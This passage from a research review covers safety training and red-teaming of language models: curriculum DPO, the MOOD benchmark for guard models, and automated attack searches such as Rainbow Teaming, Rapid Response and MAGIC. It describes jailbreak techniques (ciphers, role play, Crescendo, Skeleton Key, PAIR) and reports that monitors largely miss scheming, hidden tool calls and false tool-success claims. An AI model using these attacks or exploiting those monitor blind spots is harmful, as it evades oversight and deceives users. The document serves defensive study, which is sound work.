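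margin = similarity to the safe response − similarity to the unsafe response

A pair with a large positive margin is easy, because the model already answers roughly as it should. All the pairs were ranked by margin and divided into three equal groups for three stages of DPO, from easy to hard.

Each stage starts with the easiest pairs and adds harder ones at a slowing rate. After a fraction s of the stage, the easiest fraction √s of the pairs in the group is available, so the model can train on half the pairs a quarter of the way through and 71% halfway through. DPO limits how far a model moves from a reference copy of itself. Standard training keeps the original model as the reference, whereas the staged method updates the reference to the current model after each stage.

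Kumar and colleagues started with versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose refusal behaviour other people had removed, and compared five methods on the same data. The averages below are calculated from their results for three models on three sets of harmful requests.

| Training method | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 23.5% |
| Fixed order, easy to hard | 19.3% |
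| Growing pool, one stage | 13.9% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 19.1% |
| Three stages, growing pool within each | 9.9% |

The full method also lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%, and over-refusal on XSTest stayed close to zero. Every method used the same prompts, responses and dataset size, and almost the same number of training steps, so the improvement must come from how the training used the examples.

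That doesn't mean harder examples are better, because the growing pool gives more weight to the easy ones, which are available for longer. If the program draws evenly from the pool, a pair at position d in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, comes up 2(1 − d) times as often as average. With a single stage, the easiest tenth of the data would receive 19% of the draws and the hardest tenth only 1%. Yet this version did better than random order or a fixed order that used every pair equally. Some of the hardest pairs may be mislabelled or confusing, in which case seeing them less often would help.

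Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 24.4% of out-of-distribution requests after staged training on half of a 45,175-pair corpus, compared with 58.5% after standard training on all of it. These figures come from a single run of each method, and the results of standard training can vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points on one of the three tests in the main experiment.

The same experiment had the opposite result on the main dataset, which had only 10,931 pairs. Staged training on half of that data gave Qwen3-8B a harmful response rate of 46%, worse than the 33% from standard training on all of it. Staged training on three quarters of the data did much better than both, at 16%.

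Kumar and colleagues suggest that the method becomes more efficient as the dataset grows, but repetition could also explain the result. The larger corpus has only 4,617 prompts, with nearly ten pairs each on average, so a random half of the pairs would still include most of the prompts. Staged training on the whole corpus gave 23.2%, hardly better than on half. The larger corpus also produced much worse models overall, probably because its labels were less reliable. Llama 3 8B still gave harmful responses 65.6% of the time after staged training on all of it.

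The source data for the smaller set also had poor labels. Kumar and colleagues found that 82% of the "preferred" responses in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, and discarded most of the pairs. This supports the earlier suspicion about why Guan and colleagues got better results after filtering the same source.

The experiment also found higher rates of harmful responses for types of harm that were rare in training. Types that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. After standard training, the model gave harmful responses to 29.7% of these, compared with 16.5% for the more common types. Staged training cut both rates by about three quarters, to 7.5% and 4.4%. Thin coverage may not fully explain the gap. Some of the worst results were on political campaigning and unqualified professional advice, where the line between harmful and harmless is less clear,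 and no model produced a harmful response about child sexual abuse, even though it made up only 0.9% of the training prompts.

### Which kind of variety matters most

Including some disguised requests in the training data seems to matter more than covering many tactics or topics. The best evidence comes from WildJailbreak, where the same model wrote the refusals for both direct and disguised prompts. With the dataset size fixed, replacing half the direct prompts with disguised ones lowered the success rate of DAN templates by 32 points. In the TRIDENT experiment, going from one jailbreak method to six lowered that rate by at most 10 points. The success rate of persona prompts fell more, from 49% after training on the past-tense method alone to 9% with all six, but personas were one of the six methods, and the researchers had selected the mixture's prompts for difficulty.

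Disguised training examples probably help most against attacks that hide the harmful request well. Pham and colleagues reduced attack success on SALAD-Bench's disguised requests to about 7% with 1,000 safety examples, none of them designed as jailbreaks. The harmful request may still be easy to spot in many of the benchmark's disguised prompts.

Once the data contains a few different disguises, adding more seems to bring smaller gains. In the TRIDENT experiment, training on past-tense requests alone gave no protection against personas. Training on ReNeLLM, which combines paraphrasing, misspelling and changes of structure, gave some protection against them and came within 6 points of the six-method mixture on both outside jailbreak collections. Egida's null result fits this pattern if its models' original training already included several disguises. A new tactic should add more when it requires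 a skill that the others don't, such as reading a cipher or a rare language, because a model that recognizes a harmful request inside a role-play may still miss it when it is encoded or translated.

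## Withholding whole kinds of failure from safety classifiers

The ARMOR and Egida experiments withheld tactics and topics, but only within one kind of failure, in which a user makes a harmful request and the model complies. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), to measure whether safety training on some kinds of failure carries over to others, including ones where the user's request is innocent. MOOD tests safety classifiers (guard models) rather than chat models.

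### Why released guard models can't be used

Companies train their guard models on large safety datasets, so an outsider can rarely be sure that a kind of failure is new to a given model. Finding several new kinds would be a research project in itself. Developers would then probably train their next models on them, and the benchmark would no longer measure generalization to new kinds of failure.

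*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) shows how hard results are to interpret when researchers don't deliberately withhold kinds of failure from training. Young tested ten released guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For another model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that public prompts had leaked into the training data. But many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research, so they may instead be harder to classify.

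Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own guard models on data they controlled. They took prompts from HH-RLHF and had a language model write responses with different levels of harm. A second model scored the responses, and the researchers used the scores to label each conversation safe or unsafe. They deliberately left seven kinds of failure out of the resulting dataset, which contained 85,164 conversations. They then fine-tuned pretrained Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models to predict the labels.

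The models' pretraining data probably included internet text about flattery, insecure code and the other kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues accept this, but argue that models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mostly during later training.

### Recall on the seven withheld kinds

A guard model gives each conversation a score, and the developer chooses a threshold above which to flag it. The false positive rate is the share of safe conversations that get flagged by mistake. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the guard model catches. A guard model that flags everything has perfect recall, so Feng and colleagues fixed the false positive rate first:

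recall at 1% = share of unsafe conversations scoring above t, where 1% of familiar safe conversations score above t

The threshold t was set on 2,160 safe conversations of the same kind as the training data, allowing about 22 false alarms among them. The guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. Its recall on the withheld kinds was as follows.

| Withheld kind | What the assistant does | Test conversations | Recall |
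|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into harmful choices | 1,499 | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 583 | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its private reasoning and hides it in its answer | 1,006 | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses a tool for something the user didn't request and doesn't mention it | 1,488 | 2.8% |
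| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or impossible tool call worked | 1,458 | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 1,998 | 0.0% |

The paper's average of 38.8% is higher than the 31.3% for these seven kinds because it also counts the familiar set.

Larger models did not solve the problem. Across six guard models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the best recall was 3.1% on hidden tool calls and 0.9% on missing tools, and all six had 0.0% recall on insecure code.

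The three kinds of failure that the guard models nearly always missed involve tools or code, whereas the labelled training conversations came from chat prompts, so the format may have been too unfamiliar. These failures are also hard to detect from the response alone. For example, "Your playlist has been created" is a lie only because an earlier message reported an error, and training a guard model to detect harmful advice doesn't teach it to compare the two messages.

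The high recall on controlling responses may partly reflect examples of them in the training data. When an automated judge checked samples of the guard models' training conversations for each withheld kind of failure, it flagged 7.8% as controlling, but 1.4% or less for five of the other six kinds. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the judge. Still, 7.8% of the training set would be about 6,600 conversations, and if only a tenth of those were real matches, the guard model would have trained on more than 600 examples of controlling responses.

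Most of the data is synthetic, and some test labels look wrong. For example, one conversation in the sycophancy set contains a plain answer about a recipe for parmesan puffs, and one in the jailbreak set gives careful, lawful advice about a disputed card payment. A perfect guard model would flag neither, so it would score below 100%.

The fixed threshold can also make a guard model look worse than it is. If a model scored every piece of insecure code higher than any harmless code, but still below t, its recall would be zero. An extreme case occurred on the benchmark when Feng and colleagues had six general instruction-following models rate conversations against written principles. Five of them had 0.0% recall on every test set, including the familiar one. Feng and colleagues attribute the method's poor results to occasional bad ratings for safe conversations, which pushed the threshold too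 far out.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that a single threshold rarely suits different datasets. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and tested each on a dataset left out of its training. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. The zeros in MOOD therefore show what a guard model would miss at a realistic threshold, but they don't prove that the model had learned nothing relevant.

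### Withheld topics and withheld kinds

Guard models do much better when only the topic is new. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier trained on WildGuardMix with some risk topics removed. On three of four withheld topics, it recognized unsafe prompts about as well as a version trained on every topic. On the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2%. Copyright was also one of the harms that WildJailbreak training reduced least. A request to copy a protected work may have little in common with other harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence, which share an obvious intention to hurt someone.

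Fomin's experiments suggest that how well a classifier handles withheld data depends on whether anything similar remains in training. His data included two sets of mostly direct harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. The classifiers recognized 71.1% of the requests when he withheld one set at a time, but only 44.6% when he withheld both. For jailbreaks, withholding the whole category instead of one dataset lowered accuracy only from 70.8% to 69.8%. The two jailbreak datasets may have had little in common, since one is multilingual.

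Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, also found that transfer depends on similarity. Training a classifier to spot requests for help with cybercrime improved its detection of dangerous actions by AI agents 75% as much as training on that task directly, while less similar training data helped less. Their classifier was given a written question stating what to look for, which makes the test easier than MOOD's.

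### Separating diversity from similarity

Developers train real guard models on many more kinds of failure than the MOOD training set contains, and this breadth might help them detect new kinds. To test this, Feng and colleagues moved some of the withheld kinds into the training data. But the withheld kinds resemble one another. Adding hidden tool calls to the training data raised Gemma 2 9B's recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, probably because both involve deception about tools. A guard model trained on six kinds and tested on the seventh could therefore do well just because one of the six closely resembled it.

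To address this, the researchers compared two ways of using the same six kinds of failure. In the pooled version, they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus a different one of the six kinds. They counted a conversation from the seventh kind as caught if any of the six models flagged it. In the all-but-one version, they trained a single guard model on the original data plus all six kinds.

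Both versions benefit if one of the six kinds of failure used in training resembles the withheld seventh. In the pooled version, the guard model trained on the similar kind will catch the new failure without help from the others. If the single guard model catches more than the pool does, it must have gained something from learning the kinds together. For instance, it might have learned that hiding things from the user is bad whether or not a tool is involved.

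The table shows recall for Gemma 2 9B.

| Withheld kind | Original training data | Six guard models, pooled | One guard model, all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
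| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |

Combined training helped most with scheming and hidden tool calls, by 23 and 17 points. It made little difference to most other kinds of failure, and recall on jailbreaks was 7 points lower than with the pool. On missing tools, the pool scored 28.4%, the same as the guard model trained on hidden tool calls scored by itself, so the other five guard models contributed nothing there.

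Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the other five models. The benefit for scheming appeared in all six, ranging from 5 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 34 for Gemma 2 2B. The benefit for hidden tool calls was clear only in the three Gemma models, at 15 to 17 points. With Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, the single guard model caught slightly fewer hidden tool calls than the pool. It also caught fewer controlling responses with all six models, and fewer jailbreaks with five of them. The largest drop in jailbreak recall was with Gemma 2 27B, from 69.5% for the pool to 49.4% for the single guard model.

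Interference between tasks may be one reason for these losses. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tested guard models on 15 categories of unsafe content and concluded that different threats need different decision boundaries, which are hard to fit into a single model.

But the comparison also favours the pool. Each of its six members may flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single guard model is held to 1%. Allowing more false alarms can raise recall considerably. When Feng and colleagues let the original Gemma 2 9B guard model flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1%, its average recall, including the familiar set, rose from 38.8% to 44.1%. Trailing the pool by one or two points therefore doesn't show that diversity failed to help, and the gains on scheming are more impressive given the single model's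 stricter limit.

Even the gains may come partly from the number of added conversations, not just their variety. The single guard model trained on roughly 8,000 to 9,700 added conversations, depending on which kind was left out, while each member of the pool trained on 583 to 2,203. A guard model trained on 9,000 added conversations of one kind would have helped separate the effects of number and variety, but the test sets are too small for that comparison.

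A subtler problem is that the added conversations were all unsafe, with no harmless ones in the same formats. Every scheming conversation shows the assistant's private reasoning, and every hidden tool call comes in a conversation with tools. A guard model could raise its recall by treating these unusual formats as signs of harm, much as the model trained only on harmful disguised requests from WildJailbreak learned to refuse requests because they were disguised. The threshold was set on ordinary safe chats, so it wouldn't reveal this, but testing the guard models on honest reasoning and legitimate tool use would.

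Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diverse data alone, and the results support this. Still, adding the six other kinds usually helped. The single guard model had higher recall than the one trained on the original data in 37 of the 42 combinations of model and withheld kind. For Gemma 2 9B, average recall on a withheld kind rose from 31.3% to 51.8%. Much of this improvement came from training on similar failures, which is still useful to a developer whose next failure resembles a past one. None of the other six kinds closely resembled insecure code, and the best guard model trained on all six caught only 10.2% of it.

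It is hard to tell from just seven kinds of failure which others would behave like scheming and which like insecure code. The figures also don't transfer directly to corrective training of chat models, because a chat model has to produce a good response, while a guard model only has to recognize a bad one. Chat models have also usually had much broader training than these guard models, which might help them with a new kind of failure.

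### Flagging unfamiliar input

If a guard model can't recognize a new kind of failure, a developer can at least try to detect that a conversation is unlike the training data. Feng and colleagues added detectors for this to their guard models. One uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts each token of a new one. The other measures how far the guard model's internal activations h are from their average μ on safe training conversations:

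distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where safe conversations vary little. The researchers multiplied the detector's score by a weight and added the result to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that didn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they didn't use the withheld kinds of failure to choose it.

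Using both detectors raised Gemma 2 9B's average recall on the seven withheld kinds from 31.3% to 39.2%. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 46.3% to 70.0%, and on scheming from 37.1% to 51.4%. Recall on insecure code and both kinds of tool deception stayed below 3%. Perplexity detects tool deception poorly because only a few tokens are unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them.

Feng and colleagues also report that adding detectors to a small guard model worked better than making it 20 times larger. This held narrowly for Qwen2.5, where the 1.5B model with both detectors averaged 36.7% and the 32B model without them averaged 36.0%, including the familiar set. In the Gemma family, the 2B model with both detectors averaged 34.8%, well below the 27B model's 40.4% without them.

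*Position*, a critique of such detectors, argues that a classifier trained only on known classes can't be expected to notice unfamiliar input. For example, a network that distinguishes cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat or a dog. The Mahalanobis detector is open to this objection because it uses the guard model's own activations. But in MOOD, these activations worked better than those of the original pretrained model, with an average recall of 44.8% compared with 39.4%. Both averages again include the familiar set.

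The main drawback is false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was almost absent from the training data. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with the perplexity detector, and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector cut its false alarm rate to 7.6%, with no loss of average recall. A developer can therefore correct such false alarms with a few examples after noticing them, but would have to do so for each new language or format that users bring.

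## Training on failures found by automated search for diverse attacks

Developers can search for new kinds of failure instead of waiting for them to turn up. They have one language model write attacks on another, keep the attacks that work, and pair them with safe responses as training data. The value of this data depends on how the search works, because a simple search tends to find the same attack over and over.

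### Why a search for success repeats itself

In a common set-up, developers train an attacker model by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a classifier scores the answer for harm. Training then adjusts the attacker to increase

average harm score − λ × (distance from the original language model)

where the second term keeps the prompts close to natural text. Once the attacker has found a good attack, this formula gives it little reason to find another. If one prompt scores 0.9 and a very different one scores 0.6, the attacker raises its average by writing the first more and more often.

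In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, generated attacks on Gemma-2b-it that succeeded 98% of the time but were almost identical. Of ten other models tested, the attacks worked on only one, a Mistral model, where 91% succeeded. Training a model to resist a thousand such prompts would therefore help little more than training it to resist one.

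A bonus for novel prompts can lead an attacker to produce prompts that are new but don't work. One attacker with such a bonus found no working prompts against Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat.

### How Rainbow Teaming fills a grid

Quality-diversity search sorts solutions into kinds and looks for the best one of each kind. When the solutions are attacks, a strong attack of one kind therefore can't displace a weak attack of another.

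Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied this idea to language models using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps its best solutions in a grid called an archive. Their grid has ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of its 100 cells holds one prompt. After filling the grid with first attempts, the program repeats four steps, typically 2,000 times:

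1. Selection. It picks a random prompt from the archive as the parent and a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. Mutation. A language model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent to fit the destination's risk category and then its attack style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the parent.
3. Comparison. The target model answers the new prompt. A judge, also Llama 2 70B, compares this answer several times with the answer to the prompt already in the destination cell and votes on which is more harmful.
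4. Replacement. If the new prompt wins, it takes over the cell.

A grid with two risk categories and two styles is small enough to work through by hand. The invented scores below stand in for the judge's preferences, and a higher score means a more harmful answer.

| | Fraud, role play | Fraud, misspellings | Hacking, role play | Hacking, misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | empty |
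| After round 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| After round 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After round 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| After round 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In round 1, the program takes the fraud role play as the parent and rewrites it as a misspelled hacking request. The result scores only 0.3, but the program keeps it because its cell was empty. In round 2, the program rewrites the same parent as a hacking role play, which scores 0.7 and replaces the prompt that scored 0.2. In round 3, this new prompt is the parent, and the program rewrites it as a misspelled fraud request, which scores 0.5 and replaces the prompt that scored 0.1. In round 4, the program rewrites the misspelled hacking request as a fraud role play that scores 0.4. Although this is higher than its parent's score, the program discards it because the prompt already in that cell scores 0.6.

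A search that rewarded only success would have kept the prompt scoring 0.7 and produced variations on it. The grid also keeps the prompt scoring 0.3, and later rounds will often target that cell because it is the weakest. The program moves prompts between cells, as in rounds 2 and 3, because a trick that works for fraud may need only small changes to work for hacking. When Samvelyan and colleagues restricted mutation to a single cell, the search did worse.

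The full search found working prompts for about 92% of the cells against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against two less guarded models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. But a grid doesn't guarantee varied prompts. Without the similarity check in step 2, success rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap in wording between prompts (self-BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1) also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was filling differently labelled cells with much the same prompt. This can happen because the program files each prompt under the cell it was written for, without checking that the rewritten prompt has that cell's style.

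### Correcting a model with its own archive

To produce corrective data, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They used the 1,200 prompts from 12 archives for supervised fine-tuning, paired with refusals generated by Llama 2-chat 70B, and kept the other three archives for testing.

| Test | Attack success before | Attack success after |
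|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts from the held-out archives, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR, on requests from JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search against each model | 92% | 39% |

The near-perfect results in the first two rows come from the easiest test of generalization. Every archive has one prompt in each cell, so the training data contained 12 prompts from each cell and the test contained three more. The test prompts were new, but they covered the same combinations of risk and style as the training prompts, and the same program had written them to attack the same model.

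The experiment trained on all 100 cells, so it did not test the model on held-out cells. Such a test would be harder, and its difficulty would depend on which cells the researchers left out. If they removed only the misspelled fraud prompts, the model could still learn about fraud from the rest of that row and about misspellings from the rest of that column. Removing the whole misspellings column would test the model on a new style.

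PAIR tests a different method of attack, since it doesn't use a grid. Its success rate fell from 14% to zero after the training, which is encouraging, but the low starting rate left little room for improvement.

The new search found working prompts in about 39 of the 100 cells, although the model had trained on a dozen examples from each. This is the most useful figure because the new search could adapt to the corrected model, while the earlier searches had tuned the 300 test prompts to the uncorrected one. A model can therefore resist nearly all the existing attacks in a cell and still fail there when someone looks for new ones. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and training to help, which is plausible, but they report only one round.

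The training had little effect on general ability. The model's score fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on grade-school mathematics and from 41.2% to 40.5% on MMLU. A reward model's rating of its helpfulness fell from 0.518 to 0.513, which the researchers attribute to training only on adversarial prompts. None of these tests used harmless prompts written in the ten attack styles. This is a serious omission, because the WildJailbreak model trained only on disguised harmful requests refused more than half of the harmless ones.

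*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that the method also helped Meta evaluate and improve the safety of a released model, Llama 3. The 92% success rate against Llama 3-Instruct 8B shows that the finished model remained very vulnerable to this kind of search. It can't show how well the training worked, because Samvelyan doesn't say how much training data the method supplied.

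An archive is also partly specific to the model it came from. Prompts found against Mistral 7B worked on Llama 2-chat only 1% of the time, while prompts found against Llama 2-chat worked on Mistral 64% of the time. A developer who uses an archive from a weaker model may get varied prompts that their own model already resists.

### More prompts per cell, and attackers that learn

A single Rainbow Teaming run produces at most 100 prompts, which is few for a training set. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed this limit by keeping every prompt whose estimated probability of an unsafe answer is above 0.6. The judge scores each candidate separately instead of comparing it with the cell's current prompt, so the program can evaluate many candidates at once. Against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts, or about 100 per cell.

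Dang and colleagues report that the prompts were about as diverse as those from the original method, with both scoring 0.84 on Ministral-8B. But they calculated this score from only the best prompt in each cell, so it doesn't measure the diversity of the other 10,000. The larger archive adds examples to the same cells without covering new risks or styles. A corrected model might still need more examples per cell, since the second Rainbow Teaming search found successful attacks in many cells that were already covered. However, the *RainbowPlus* experiments didn't measure the effect of training on the attacks.

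Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained attacker models to fill the grid, instead of having a fixed model rewrite prompts. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, for 154 cells, and they divided the styles among four attackers. The program asks an attacker for a prompt with a given category and style, and the reward is the average of

P(answer has the requested category) × P(prompt has the requested style) × P(answer is unsafe)

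over the target's answers. An attacker that drifts back to its favourite trick gets a low reward because the second factor is small. This also corrects a weakness in Rainbow Teaming, which takes the style of a rewritten prompt on trust.

The trained attackers covered 96% of the cells against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 40% for Rainbow Teaming on the same grid. A cell counts as covered if it contains any prompt, even an ineffective one, so the harm scores are more informative. Averaged over all 154 cells, they were about 0.66 for the trained attackers and 0.21 for Rainbow Teaming. The advantage over other trained attackers remained when a different model relabelled the styles. These comparisons favour the new method, because it was the only trained attacker rewarded for filling the grid that the researchers used for scoring.

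### Searching for variety without a grid

Lee and colleagues propose a method without categories. It uses a technique called GFlowNets to train the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. In the earlier example of two prompts with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker would write the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, instead of always writing the first. The reward combines how harmful the target's answer is with how natural the prompt sounds.

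This worked poorly on its own against safety-trained models, where successful prompts are rare. The researchers therefore saved the good prompts the attacker found during training and trained a fresh copy of the original attacker to imitate them all equally. The success rate against Gemma-2b-it rose from 12% to 85%. The prompts also worked on all ten other models, between 23% and 77% of the time.

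Lee and colleagues tested whether better attacks make better safety training data. They collected 1,024 prompts from each of six attack methods and had Gemma-2b-it write a refusal for each prompt. They then trained six copies of the model, one on each method's data, and tested every copy on prompts from all six methods. The number of examples and the source of the refusals were the same for every copy, so the training sets differed mainly in the variety and difficulty of their prompts.

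The copy trained on the two-stage method's prompts was the most robust to attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods, and its scores on six general tests hardly changed. None of the other five copies could withstand the two-stage attacks. Some of them had trained on varied prompts that rarely worked, and one on prompts that nearly always worked but were all alike. The result suggests that training prompts need to be both varied and difficult.

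The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The rival reinforcement learning attacks included REINFORCE, which produces essentially one prompt, and the novelty method, whose prompts had never worked on Gemma-2b-it even before this training, so resisting them shows little. The copy trained on two-stage prompts was also the only one trained on attacks like the hardest ones in the test. A new search against each trained copy, like the one in *Rainbow Teaming*, would have been a fairer comparison.

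### From one observed attack to a thousand variants

Searches like these run before anyone has reported an attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how much a developer can do after seeing a new attack once. A language model summarizes the strategy in the observed prompt and then imitates it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 times. The developer uses these variants, along with ordinary harmless queries, to train a guard model that checks prompts before they reach the chat model, which doesn't change.

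The researchers tested six attack strategies, each in a form that had supplied the observed example and in an altered form that had not.

| Strategy | Form seen in training | Unseen form |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Morse code |
| ReNeLLM | Request nested in a table or a program | Request nested in a paragraph |
| Many-shot | Many examples of a model complying | More examples |
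| Crescendo | Gradual escalation in plain text | The same in Base64 or altered spelling |
| PAIR | Repeatedly revised prompts | The same with translated or misspelled words |
| Skeleton Key | Request to answer with a warning | The same with a prescribed opening |

With one observed example per strategy, the best method cut attack success by 99.6% on the seen forms and 93.6% on the unseen ones, averaged over three chat models. With those reductions, an attack that had worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time in a seen form and 3% in an unseen one.

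Peng and colleagues also tested variety separately from the amount of training, which the dataset-size experiments on chat models did not do. When they used fewer variants, they repeated them to keep the dataset the same size. Training on the observed prompts alone left an average attack success rate of 12% across the seen and unseen forms, compared with about 1.3% when training used up to 1,000 variants per strategy. Different variants were therefore far more useful than repetitions of one example, at least for a guard model.

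Another defence used text-matching rules written by a language model to block the attacks. After one example, the rules reduced successful attacks of the seen forms more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the unseen forms than the trained guard model did. Such rules check only the characters in a prompt, not whether the request is harmful. Good results on more prompts of a familiar form are therefore weak evidence that a defence has learned anything beyond surface patterns.

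In *Rapid Response*, "out of distribution" means a new version of a strategy that the guard model has already trained on. Morse code is new, for example, but the guard model had already learned from other ciphers that encoded requests can be attacks. All six strategies were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't measure protection against a seventh. The method's main benefit is that it shortens the time a new strategy keeps working after someone notices it. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, this may not be enough when a single harmful answer could do great damage.

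False alarms increased only slightly, but the harmless queries used for training and testing all came from ordinary conversations in WildChat. A harmless question written in Morse code would be a harder test for the guard model.

### Attackers and defenders that train together

Another response to an adaptive search is to keep it running throughout training. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training an attacker and a defender, keeping one fixed while the other trains. The attacker learns to rewrite requests to get past the defender, and the defender then trains on the rewritten requests. Half of the 30,000 starting requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing them. The attacker begins with supervised training on 20 known ways of rewriting a request, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks.

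They prove that at the equilibrium of this game, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt, provided each one has a safe response. But this result applies to a defender that has already found the best response to every prompt, including those the attacker never writes. Actual training improves the defender only on the prompts it receives.

The defender became safer on fixed test prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate on one set of disguised requests fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. The researchers then ran several outside attack methods against the trained model, using requests from HarmBench and GPT-4o as the judge. The table below includes Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

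| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 22.5% | 11.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

MAGIC did best against every attack in the table. It was not trained on any of these attack methods, so the improvement is generalization. But success rates remained high, and the strongest attack still worked more than half the time.

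The choice of judge may explain some of the contrast with the fixed tests. Qwen3Guard, a guard model, supplied the reward during training and also judged the fixed tests. On direct HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard found that the original model gave harmful answers to 25.0% of requests, and GPT-4o found 25.6%. After training, the figures were 1.9% and 13.4%. The two evaluations may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that the model learned partly to give answers that Qwen3Guard would rate as safe.

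Wen and colleagues also retrained the same model without some parts of the method.

| Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless disguised prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Attacker that never changes | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Attacker without the initial training | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
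| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The full method had the highest attack success rate of the four trained versions, but it refused fewer harmless requests than the other versions with an attacker. The second and third rows show the value of having an attacker at all. The defender trained on direct requests alone reached the same attack success rate but refused about half of the harmless disguised prompts. The benefit of letting the attacker keep learning is less clear, because this raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered by 13 points but also raised attack success by 7 points. However, these tests use fixed prompts, and an adaptive attacker might be more useful for preparing a model for adaptive attacks.

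### Attacks that nobody named

People choose the axes of the grid, so even a full archive covers only the risks and styles they thought to name. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed axes as a limitation of Rainbow Teaming, and Dang and colleagues say the same of RainbowPlus.

The grid in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* leaves out many kinds of attack. Its 11 styles include slang, role play, misspellings and hypotheticals, but no ciphers or other encodings, although Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt found that Base64 was one of GPT-4's clearest weaknesses. All the attacks are single messages. The researchers took their list of styles from Rainbow Teaming, which lacked plainly stated requests, so they added these as the eleventh style. Mining the chat logs of real users for WildJailbreak, in contrast, turned up thousands of types of tactic.

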